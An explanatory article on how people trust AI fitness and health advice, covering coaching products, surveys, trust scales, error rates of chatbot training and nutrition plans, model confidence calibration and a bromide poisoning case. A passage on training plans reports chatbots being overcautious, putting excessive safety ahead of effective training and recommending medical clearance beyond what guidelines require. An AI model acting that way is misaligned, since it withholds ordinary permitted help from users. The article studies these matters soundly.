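# Overtrust and undertrust in AI fitness and health advice

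## What trust in AI fitness and health advice means and how it is measured

AI fitness and health advice is guidance on exercise, food, sleep and recovery that a computer system produces for a particular person, usually from what the person types and what a watch or ring records. A chatbot may write a training plan or a week of meals on request. A running app may reset tomorrow's pace, and a wristband may recommend a rest day after a bad night. Coaches and dietitians have always given such advice, but the software is cheap, answers at any hour and gives users few ways to check what it tells them. Users therefore have to decide how far to trust it, and they can err by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice. Researchers have studied both mistakes at length, but mostly with medical questions, quizzes and prediction games, so much of what can be said about runners and dieters is inferred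 from studies of other tasks.

### The advice and who takes it

Google took its Health Coach, which runs on the company's Gemini models, out of preview on 19 May 2026. It costs $9.99 a month and works for people who own a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch. The coach sets weekly targets and suggests what to do each day based on the user's readiness (an estimate of how prepared the body is for effort), progress so far and the weather. It also offers meal plans and can advise rest without being asked. Google's *A new, personal health coach is coming to Fitbit* gives the example of a user who wakes with low readiness after a poor night, and the coach suggests an easier week.

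OpenAI began rolling out Health in ChatGPT to American users on 23 July 2026. Users who connect Apple Health let the chatbot use their sleep, activity and workout data, including data that WHOOP, Oura, Garmin and Strava share with Apple Health. A screenshot in OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) shows the chatbot recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner to someone who had missed a workout. OpenAI states in its help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, that the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

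Smaller makers sell narrower versions. The watch company Suunto has a paid chat coach that builds workouts, plans and routes from the owner's own data, according to *Suunto AI Coach is free for three months, then paid* (the5krunner, 2026). Some plans that look machine-made are partly written by people. *Is Runna AI?* (the5krunner, 2026) reports that Runna, a popular running app, told the trade blog that human coaches write its plans and an algorithm then adjusts paces and sessions. A runner who trusts Runna is therefore partly trusting its coaches, even if she doesn't know it.

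KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% turn to AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Nutrition and exercise were narrowly the most common subject in a late 2025 Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Among respondents who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise and 58% about physical symptoms (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*).

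West Health-Gallup found that 24% of US adults had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days. That is surprisingly close to the survey's headline figure of 25% who have used AI for health information at all. The two figures come from different questions, and a list of topics probably reminds people of uses they forget when asked a general question. OpenAI reports a far larger number, more than 300 million people a week worldwide, up from 230 million in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that January, but its count includes lab results and doctors' appointments as well as workouts.

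Among the recent users Gallup surveyed, 33% trusted AI-generated health information, 34% distrusted it, and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Yet 14% said the advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider within the past month.

### Trust and the things people mistake for it

Figures like Gallup's make sense only if trust and action are separate. Trust here means an attitude, the user's belief that the system's advice is good enough to act on. Reliance is the behaviour of letting that advice decide or change what one does. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is an experiment on risk warnings for health chatbots, and its tasks included healthy-lifestyle guidance. It takes the distinction between trust and reliance from Lee and See, whose work on trust in automation most of the field follows. It also cites evidence that the difficulty and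 uncertainty of a task can change how much people rely on a system without changing how much they trust it.

Compliance means carrying out a particular recommendation, such as today's run or this week's meal plan, while engagement means continuing to use a system or follow its programme over weeks or months.

Suppose a runner wakes with a sore shin four weeks into a training plan, on a day when her app has scheduled a 12 km run. The app might display only the instruction to run 12 km, or it might add that, with that shin, there is perhaps a 40% chance she would do better to rest. This situation is ordinary. Google lists "I've injured my foot" among the messages a user might send its coach to change a plan, and on the same page warns people in pain not to rely on the coach to judge whether an exercise is safe.

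Compliance, reliance and engagement are different behaviours, and none of them alone shows that a person trusts the advice. If an app recommends a 12 km run, a runner complies by running 12 km, but she relies on the app only if the advice changes what she does. If she already meant to run 12 km, she complies without relying on it. If she meant to rest but the advice leads her to jog 5 km, she relies on it without complying. She might also follow the plan while thinking it is guesswork, because her club meets that morning or because she has paid for the subscription. Engagement is measured over a longer period, but she may still be opening the app months later for its maps rather than its advice.

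Overtrust is trusting advice more than its accuracy warrants, and undertrust is trusting it less. Researchers can't observe either directly, so they infer both from how people respond to advice whose accuracy the researchers can check.

| | She follows the advice | She does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right:** the shin can take 12 km | Sound reliance: she gets a useful session | Undertrust: she loses the session for nothing |
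| **Advice wrong:** the run will injure her | Overtrust: she gets hurt | Sound rejection: she rests and the shin settles |

A runner's decision on one morning is weak evidence of whether she trusts an app too much or too little. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, point out that a model with 90% accuracy still fails in a tenth of cases, and that predicting which tenth is hard. A runner who always followed such an app would be classed as overtrusting it one day in ten, but it would be unfair to call her gullible. The important measure is trust calibration, the match between how much she trusts the advice and how often it is right, and judging it takes many mornings.

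Judging whether reliance is appropriate also requires knowing the correct answer, as researchers do with a quiz. Zhou and colleagues observe that reliance on health information is hard to score this way because the people seeking it often cannot verify what they get. A sore shin is easier to score than most health questions, since the runner will at least learn something by the evening about whether the advice was right. Such information, received after she has acted, is called outcome feedback.

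Calibration can also describe the system. Confidence calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an app recommends a hundred runs, each marked "60% sure", and about sixty turn out to have been good advice, its confidence is well calibrated, even though 60% is a modest success rate. If the run injures her, the flat instruction is a confident error, meaning wrong advice stated as if it were certain or nearly so. The 40% doubt in the other version is a hedge, because it concerns this particular run and her shin. Google's notice that "Your coach is AI and can make mistakes" is a disclaimer, because it applies equally to all advice, whether or not anything hurts.

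### Asking people how much they trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had participants work through 30 problems with an AI assistant and rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. A single rating is quick enough to collect repeatedly, so researchers can track changes in trust. But they usually write the question themselves, so two experiments that both report "trust" may have asked about rather different things.

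Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, argue that most longer questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness, meaning the qualities people attribute to the system, when the aim is to measure the user's own attitude. The most widely cited questionnaire, the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, also includes an item on whether the system behaves in an underhanded manner, which someone looking at a meal plan has no obvious way to judge.

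People complete the TAIGHA scale just after reading one piece of AI health advice. They rate ten statements from 1 to 5. Five concern trust ("I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice") and five concern distrust ("I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks"). Each set covers both beliefs about results and feelings such as comfort or unease. Kopka and colleagues score the two sets separately because someone can feel reassured by a plan and still think it risky, and because changing how an app presents its advice might reduce distrust without increasing trust. A four-item version, with two statements of each kind, suits studies in which trust is not the main question.

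To test the scale, Kopka and colleagues gave each of 385 people in the UK one of 27 written cases of illness. Participants chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and looking after the problem at home, then read advice from an OpenAI model and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, the trust score had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to the AI's recommendation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.24 for the general survey and 0.07 for a questionnaire on people's overall readiness to trust technology.

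TAIGHA is the best of the three, but it leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Kopka and colleagues attribute part of this to their crude measure of reliance, which misses people who look for a second source or follow only part of the advice. The result also comes from symptom checking rather than fitness advice, and from a single encounter. Their study did not test whether the scale can track a runner's trust over twelve weeks of training.

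### Watching what people do

The alternative is to record a person's decision both before and after the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason use the switch rate, which is the share of cases where a person changed to the AI's answer after first giving a different one. The rate excludes cases where the first answer matched the AI's, because nobody can tell what the advice contributed to those decisions. If the runner's first decision differs from her app's advice on 20 mornings and she switches to the app's advice on 12 of them, her switch rate is 12/20, or 60%.

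If researchers also know whether the app was right on each of the same 20 mornings, they can measure under-reliance and over-reliance, which the switch rate alone doesn't show. Suppose the app was right on 15 mornings and she rejected its advice on 5 of them, an under-reliance rate of 33%. If she accepted its advice on 2 of the 5 mornings when it was wrong, her over-reliance rate was 40%. Some experimenters also let participants bet money on whether the system will be right, so those who overstate their trust risk losing money.

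Switching suits choices like running or resting. When the advice is a quantity, in minutes or calories, people often go part of the way, and the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first judgement and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A user plans to exercise for 30 minutes, an app advises 50, and she settles on 40. She has moved 10 of the 20 minutes between her plan and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 10/20 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had kept to 30 minutes and 1 if she had changed to 50.

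The weight can also be above 1 or below 0. If she decides on 60 minutes, it is 30/20 = 1.5, because she has gone past the advice. If she cuts back to 20, it is −10/20 = −0.5, because she has moved away from it. Ahn and colleagues call the first overshooting and the second contradicting. They also call them "overtrust" and "undertrust", which can be confusing because these labels, as they use them, don't depend on whether the advice was good. Someone who overshoots to 60 minutes has made no mistake if 60 was the right amount.

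The formula can give extreme values when the first judgement is already close to the advice. If someone plans 48 minutes, is advised to do 50 and settles on 45, the weight is −1.5, even though the plan changed by only three minutes. Ahn and colleagues, whose participants gave percentages, excluded every case where the first judgement and the advice were less than 15 points apart. A more awkward limitation for fitness is that both the switch rate and the weight of advice need a first judgement, and many people open the app because they have no plan for the day.

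### Why a high trust score is not a good result in itself

Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose invented patients with help from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. The doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Higher trust therefore went with accepting more advice, both good and bad. Since these were professionals working in their own field, there is no particular reason to expect runners to be more discerning about training load.

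Across Srinivasan and Thomason's studies, trust ratings correlated with the switch rate at between 0.80 and 0.95, which seems to conflict with the 0.35 for TAIGHA. Most of the gap probably comes from how the correlations were calculated. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions at each level of trust and correlated the levels with the pooled rates, which averages out individual differences. Kopka and colleagues instead compared each person's trust with a single choice. Trust ratings may therefore predict the behavior of a large group of users much better than they predict one person's decision.

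People can rely more on an AI without making much better decisions. Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict which couples would want a second date after speed dating, a task at which the AI was more accurate than they were on average. In both experiments, participants gave more weight to the AI's advice when they were shown how each case had turned out. Their accuracy clearly improved in only one experiment, and that gain was smaller than the increase in their reliance.

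This is why Zhou and colleagues, like many in the field, aim for appropriate reliance rather than the highest possible trust. Suppose a company gave its running app a warmer voice without changing its training plans, and average trust rose from 6 to 9 out of 10. If runners behave at all like the doctors, more of them would then run 12 km when their shins needed rest.

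## How often the advice is wrong and how sure it sounds

Judging whether a runner trusts her app too much requires knowing how often the app is right. Published error rates for AI advice on exercise and food range from zero to well over half, and much of that spread comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted as a mistake. Well-known cases, such as the man who developed bromide poisoning after asking ChatGPT about replacing table salt, don't show how often the advice is wrong.

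### Training plans

*The AI recommendation paradox* (2026), a systematic review in the journal *Biology of Sport*, covers 24 studies of exercise advice from large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The reviewers searched for work up to June 2025, so nearly all the studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and two also tried Google's Gemini. In eleven studies, experts graded written plans, usually for invented people. Seven looked at how people used or judged the software, and only six had anyone do the exercises.

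Three of those six compared ChatGPT's plan with a human expert's, and the human plan did better in all three. Masagca, who had the largest group (87 untrained students), found that the human-made programme improved cardiovascular endurance more, and that women on ChatGPT's plan made no significant gains. Genç and colleagues gave ten men a GPT-4 plan and ten men a personal trainer, and only the trainer's group improved on every measure. But the trainer also supervised the sessions and adjusted them, so the comparison is partly between having a coach and not having one. In a pilot by Philuek and colleagues, however, six overweight students who followed ChatGPT's plan lost weight compared with three who got no plan.

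The reviewers found safety flaws in 14 of the 24 studies, or 58%. This figure doesn't measure the share of plans that were dangerous. The reviewers' definition of unsafe advice included leaving out a necessary health check as well as recommending a harmful exercise.

The worst failures involved people with a medical condition. Akrimi and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o write plans for invented patients with type 2 diabetes, one of whom also had diabetic retinopathy (damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye). That patient's plan combined hard intervals with heavy lifting and rapid head movements, and included no warning that these could detach a retina. Dergaa and colleagues reported that GPT-4 often suggested exercises such as heavy deadlifts to people with a history of slipped discs, without advice on modifying them. Saraç and colleagues found that the AI recommended starting weights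 and heart-rate zones for an obese beginner that were well above those expert trainers chose.

Other mistakes made the advice too cautious. Dergaa and colleagues also criticized GPT-4 for putting excessive safety ahead of effective training. When Zaleski and colleagues checked ChatGPT's advice for 26 clinical populations, 53% of the inaccuracies concerned medical clearance. The chatbot recommended clearance before exercise in more cases than guidelines require. A user who ignores such overcautious advice isn't undertrusting the system.

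A second systematic review, *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?*, includes ten studies of training programmes and reports somewhat better plans. ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4.5 and Gemini generally produced programmes of moderate to good quality when given structured requests. Health screening was again a weak point, as was higher-intensity training, and experts often had to revise the plans.

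The *Biology of Sport* reviewers would let a healthy 30-year-old use a chatbot for ideas about a 5 km schedule. They want a professional to approve any plan for someone with a history of muscle, bone or joint injury, which probably rules out unsupervised use for many runners.

### Common questions and leading questions

Chatbots look much stronger on general questions. For *ChatGPT Outperforms Personal Trainers in Answering Common Exercise Training Questions*, D’hoe, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked nine working trainers to each submit the question their clients ask most, along with their own answer, and then put each question to ChatGPT 3.5 once. Eighteen other trainers and nine scientists scored the answers from 0 to 10 for scientific correctness, clarity and usefulness, without knowing that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair.

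ChatGPT scored higher overall on six of the nine questions, and the trainers on none. The widest gap was on how to lose abdominal fat, where ChatGPT averaged 7.96 and the trainer 5.49. On how to train around pain, the question closest to a sore shin, ChatGPT also scored higher overall (7.99 to 7.07), but the two answers did not clearly differ in scientific correctness.

This is a decent result for a model that was already old when the study ran in 2024, but the study has limits. D'hoe and colleagues had hoped for 17 trainers but got nine. ChatGPT's answers averaged 241 words, compared with 140 for the trainers' answers. A trainer in a gym would also normally ask the client something before answering. Most importantly, the scores measure which answers graders preferred, not how often ChatGPT or the trainers were wrong.

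An audit by Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open* seems to suggest the opposite. In February 2025 they asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm.

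Nutrition and athletic performance were among the worst subjects. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, gives the results for each topic as z-scores, which measure how far a result is from what would be expected if the topic made no difference. Higher scores are worse. Nutrition scored +4.35 and athletic performance +3.74, while cancer scored −2.12 and vaccines −2.57. The overall figure of 49.6% therefore probably understates how badly the chatbots did on nutrition and athletic performance.

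The study by Tiller and colleagues probably also overstates how badly chatbots do with ordinary questions, because it chose subjects prone to misinformation and worded the prompts to push the models towards bad advice. Tiller has used raw milk as an example. Someone with no opinion might ask whether it is good for athletes, and a chatbot can simply answer no. Someone who already believes in it is more likely to ask what the benefits are, and a good answer must then reject the premise instead of listing benefits as asked.

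The format of the questions also mattered. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. These prompts typically asked for a list, and each item in a list is another chance to include a bad suggestion.

Some arithmetic shows how much the mix of questions can matter. Suppose a chatbot gives problematic answers to 50% of leading questions and 10% of neutral ones, and that one in five real questions is leading. The 10% and the one in five are invented for illustration. Its overall rate would be

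0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

which is far below the audit's figure, though the chatbot is no better at handling a leading question.

The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem, but Tiller gave NBC News a reasonable defence, quoted in HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice*: "A lot of people are asking exactly those questions." Jeukendrup, one of the audit's authors, similarly argues in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that headlines, fears and earlier beliefs shape what people type. A dieter who already believes a cleanse will work may get wrong advice at a rate closer to the audit's than to any average.

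Evidence from medicine suggests that patients' own questions also often get problematic answers. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on patients' requests for medical advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13%.

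A chatbot can beat the average trainer at explaining how often to exercise and still recommend something useless when a user asks for it, so the trainer comparison and the audit don't really contradict each other. On the question of how often to exercise, the trainers scored 5.43 out of 10 for scientific correctness and ChatGPT scored 8.26. To find out whether people would be better off asking a human, someone would have to put the audit's leading questions to the trainers.

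### Sports nutrition and newer models

In October 2024, Solomon and Laye tested six chatbots against published guidelines for endurance athletes (*The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence*, 2025). Accuracy ranged from 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 31% for Claude Pro, a $20-a-month subscription that ran the small Claude 3 Haiku model in their test. On multiple-choice questions based on a certification exam, Claude Pro again came last with 61%, while the free version of Claude, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came first with 89%.

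Solomon and Laye scored accuracy by how much of the expected answer appeared, so a chatbot lost marks for leaving out a recommended protein intake as well as for getting it wrong. Claude Pro's 31% therefore doesn't mean that 69% of what it wrote was false. Omissions may be harder for a dieter to notice than errors, because she has no number to look up.

The scoping review *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine* reports that AI nutrition advice is better on carbohydrate, hydration and protein timing than on vitamin and mineral supplements or disordered eating.

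A more recent test shows considerable progress in avoiding plain errors. In *Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models*, Sun, Chu and colleagues (2026) invented a 39-year-old, 58 kg woman who wanted to finish a marathon in four hours. In April 2026 they asked five models 15 questions on her behalf, ten times each, for 750 answers. They found no hard scientific errors in the models' plans for eating before the race or refuelling during it.

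The numbers were much less steady. Here are the lowest and highest amounts of carbohydrate each model recommended across ten answers to the same question, and what they would add up to over four hours:

| Model | Carbohydrate per hour | Total over four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50–60 g | 200–240 g |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 30–90 g | 120–360 g |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30–90 g | 120–360 g |
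| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15–120 g | 60–480 g |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 5–145 g | 20–580 g |

Sun and colleagues considered 30 to 90 g of carbohydrate an hour reasonable, and three of the five models stayed within that range. One Doubao answer set a target of 115 to 145 g an hour but gave a schedule of energy gels that supplied only 37.5 to 45 g. A runner who followed the schedule would have stayed within the range, while one who followed the target would have tried to eat about three times as much.

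The models also still left out information. When the woman asked about supplements, four of the five never mentioned relative energy deficiency in sport, a condition in which athletes eat too little for the training they do. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in five of ten answers. But when another question directly raised risks specific to women, ChatGPT covered all seven points the researchers were looking for every time, so a runner could get the information if she already knew to ask for it.

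Other recent results are mixed. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* examined 290 answers to questions about vegetarian and vegan diets and found potentially harmful content from all five chatbots tested. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about wrist injuries, though none of the 44 met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. Four of the eight came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and four from Copilot. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, which is encouraging, but eleven answers per chatbot are too few to rule out an error rate of about 10%.

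### How the doubt gets lost

A marathon runner who asks an AI only once how much carbohydrate she needs gets a single number, with no sign that asking again might produce one twice as large. The advice can also leave out uncertainty about her body and her data.

Errors often begin with facts the system doesn't have. Suppose the runner with the sore shin asks for a half-marathon plan and forgets to mention last year's stress fracture. The chatbot produces a plan that would suit a typical runner of her age and pace, with no warning that her injury history is missing. In *Should AI Be Your Personal Trainer?* (Zucker, 2026), physical therapist Katy Vieira says a clinician would also consider how someone moves, how much load the tissue can take, and how the person is responding over time.

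In the second systematic review, more detailed and better structured requests substantially improved training plans, but in Solomon and Laye's test, detailed prompts raised Claude's accuracy and did little for ChatGPT or Gemini. A chatbot can also ask for missing details. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so before answering some of the marathon questions, but only in two to four runs out of ten.

Cameras may fill part of the gap. Zucker describes an experiment in which 216 people trained for 16 weeks with an app that tracked their movements through a phone camera with 97.2% accuracy. Their results were comparable to those of a programme run by human trainers. But the participants were young, healthy and mostly male, and the researchers warn that the software may miss subtle compensating movements or exercises unsuited to a particular injury.

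The measurements behind the advice also contain errors. A watch records raw signals at the wrist, and the manufacturer's proprietary algorithm turns them into a heart rate or an estimate of energy burned. An app may then combine several estimates into one readiness score. A runner who sees a score of 78 can't tell whether the data would support 70 or 86 equally well.

*Reducing bias and enhancing equity in AI-enabled precision nutrition* (Mai, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reviews errors in these inputs. Sensors drift over time, wrist devices can miss leg movements, and optical and motion sensors are less accurate for people with darker skin or a higher body mass index. Food records are worse. Studies that check them against biological markers find that people with a high body mass index or little education under-report their energy and protein intake by 20% to 30%. Photographing meals avoids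 some of this under-reporting, but apps have underestimated the energy in some Asian mixed dishes by as much as 76%.

Averaging reduces such errors if they are random, but not if they are systematic. If a watch reads a little high one day and a little low the next, a month's average removes most of the error. Under-reporting goes in the same direction every day, so a longer record only makes the wrong figure look more reliable.

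Suppose a man eats 2,500 kcal a day and burns 2,400, which his watch measures correctly. He leaves a quarter of his food out of his app, so it records 1,875 kcal and shows a daily deficit of 525 kcal when he really has a surplus of 100. Any advice the app bases on that deficit will be wrong, even if the nutritional principles behind it are sound, and after a month of gaining weight he may well blame the advice.

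A language model writes by predicting likely sequences of words, and it can state a guess as firmly as a fact. *Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem* describes chatbots giving fluent explanations, neat tables and precise numbers even when they have had to infer the serving size or cooking method. A chatbot can say "Your lunch was 640 kcal" in the same words whether it took the number from a label or guessed how much oil was in the pan.

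In the *BMJ Open* audit, chatbots answered confidently with few caveats and refused only two of 250 questions, both put to Meta AI. Their references also made the answers seem rigorous, but Jeukendrup reports that no chatbot produced a complete and accurate reference list for any prompt.

Cautious wording isn't a reliable sign of quality either. The audit's criticisms included "hedging language that provided false balance" between scientific and unscientific claims, as quoted in eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. If the evidence against a supplement is strong, a chatbot that calls the matter unsettled overstates the doubt.

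Users can't identify a bad exercise plan by its lack of safety warnings if almost every plan includes them. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 20 exercise plans for each of six people. All 360 plans listed situations in which the person should not exercise, and between 94% and 99% of each model's plans included warnings.

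### Asking the model how sure it is

An experiment with medical exam questions suggests that users would learn little by asking an AI for a confidence score. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, had nine models answer 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o. Typical stated confidence was much higher, from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, which was right only about 60% of the time.

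The researchers also recorded token probabilities, which chatbot users don't normally see. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. The answer on screen may be the same plain "B" whether the model gave "B" a probability of 97% or gave "B" 45% and "D" 40%.

Bentegeac and colleagues compared the two signals using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the model. Token probability did better for every model, scoring from about 0.7 to 0.87.

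GPT-3.5's stated confidence scores barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. At the best cut-off, 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones counted as confident. GPT-4o's token probabilities were far more useful. Answers above the best cut-off, a probability that rounds to 100%, were right 98% of the time, and answers below it were right 66% of the time.

The token probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but they were generally too high, so a probability of 95% did not mean a 95% chance of being right. The larger models were better calibrated. GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on average, compared with more than 40 for Phi-3-Mini. The tests date from 2024, and newer models may well have improved further.

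The method would be harder to apply to fitness advice than to exam questions. An exam answer is a single letter, but a training plan contains hundreds of tokens. A low probability for "jog" may only mean that "run" would have worked as well. The probabilities also depend on what the user has typed. If the runner never mentions her shin, a model could assign a very high probability to "12 km" when she ought to rest.

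## What people believe before they have tested the advice

A runner who opens a coaching app for the first time can judge its first recommendation only by how it reads, who or what seems to have written it, and whether it fits what she already believes about training. At this stage, people accept bad advice that reads well and rate good advice lower because a machine wrote it. Most of the evidence again comes from medical questions, with a little from nutrition.

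### Bad answers that read well

The best-known evidence of overtrust is an MIT study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answer them too. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no), and the researchers used these judgments to place 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group.

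In the main experiment, 96 members of the public read ten questions each, with one answer per question. HealthTap's doctors wrote some of the answers and the AI wrote the rest, which included both high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers. The participants didn't know which was which.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
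| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Inclination to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the AI's accurate answers higher than the doctors' on validity and trustworthiness, by more than chance would explain. They also rated its inaccurate answers slightly higher than the doctors', but those differences could be due to chance, as could all the differences in the bottom row. The safest conclusion is that people trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as they trusted doctors'. Kopka and colleagues describe the study more strongly, writing that patients often trust AI recommendations more than clinicians' even when the AI is demonstrably incorrect. But these participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and they had not been told which answers came from an AI.

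Some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been incomplete rather than false, because an answer fell into the low-accuracy group even if three of the four doctors said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes".

In one of the questions, an American football player asked how to tape his hands and fingers to prevent injury. The doctor warned that tape can roll up into a ring, tighten as the player moves and cut off circulation, but he typed so carelessly that the warning is hard to follow. GPT-3's answer was neatly written, but it was to tape the fingers together so that they couldn't move independently, with no mention of tightness. A reader who has never taped a finger could easily prefer GPT-3's answer.

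The ratings fit that explanation. Participants said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors', whether or not the AI was accurate, even though the answers were similar in length and did not clearly differ on a standard readability formula. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that users may mistake polished language for reliability and skip checking when it matters most.

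People were also largely unaware that they couldn't tell the sources apart. Shekar and colleagues asked another 98 participants to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. The participants were right about half the time, and their confidence averaged roughly 3.9 out of 5 whether they had guessed correctly or not.

The study used GPT-3, which is now very old. People would probably trust a current model more, and with better reason, so the study can't show how large the mismatch between trust and quality is today. It does show that people can trust a weak answer because it is written fluently, and current models write at least as fluently as GPT-3.

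### The man who replaced his salt

The bromide case shows how far someone may follow a first piece of advice, though it is less clear what the advice was. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

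After he recovered, he said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

His doctors never saw the conversation, and they say they will never know exactly what answers he got. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They wrote that he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

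ChatGPT did somewhat better in another test. According to the news report *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, it listed bromide as a substitute only in cleaning or disinfecting, and mentioned hot tubs.

Later accounts are often more definite than the doctors were. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, published in August 2026, states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, and DeVerna and colleagues write that the man was following its advice. They may be right, and if ChatGPT told him to eat bromide, this is a clear case of overtrust in an AI. But if it listed bromide as a chemical substitute and he came up with the idea of eating it, he trusted his own reading of the answer too much, and the chatbot failed by not asking what the substitute was for. Either way, he already thought chloride was harmful, and the answer gave him a way to act on that belief.

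Current chatbots handle the question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots, and none made the bromide mistake. He concluded that the problem now is what the answers leave out. This was one writer's informal trial, but the results agree with the marathon tests by Sun and colleagues, in which the models made no hard errors about fuelling but also left things out.

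Nobody knows how common such cases are. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a doctor's advice leaves an entry in the patient's chart and a harmful drug leads to a report to regulators, while a chatbot conversation leaves no record outside the company that runs it. The man's doctors only learned he had used ChatGPT because he recovered enough to tell them.

### The same advice from a machine

Psychologists named both tendencies before ChatGPT existed. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. The term originally described people who had just seen an algorithm make a mistake, but researchers now also use it for reluctance that people have before they see the algorithm perform. In algorithm appreciation, people give advice more weight because they think an algorithm produced it.

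Two large reviews from 2025 tried to establish whether aversion to AI or appreciation of it is more common. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of more than 160 earlier studies with over 80,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and that the task needs no personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer the human if either condition fails.

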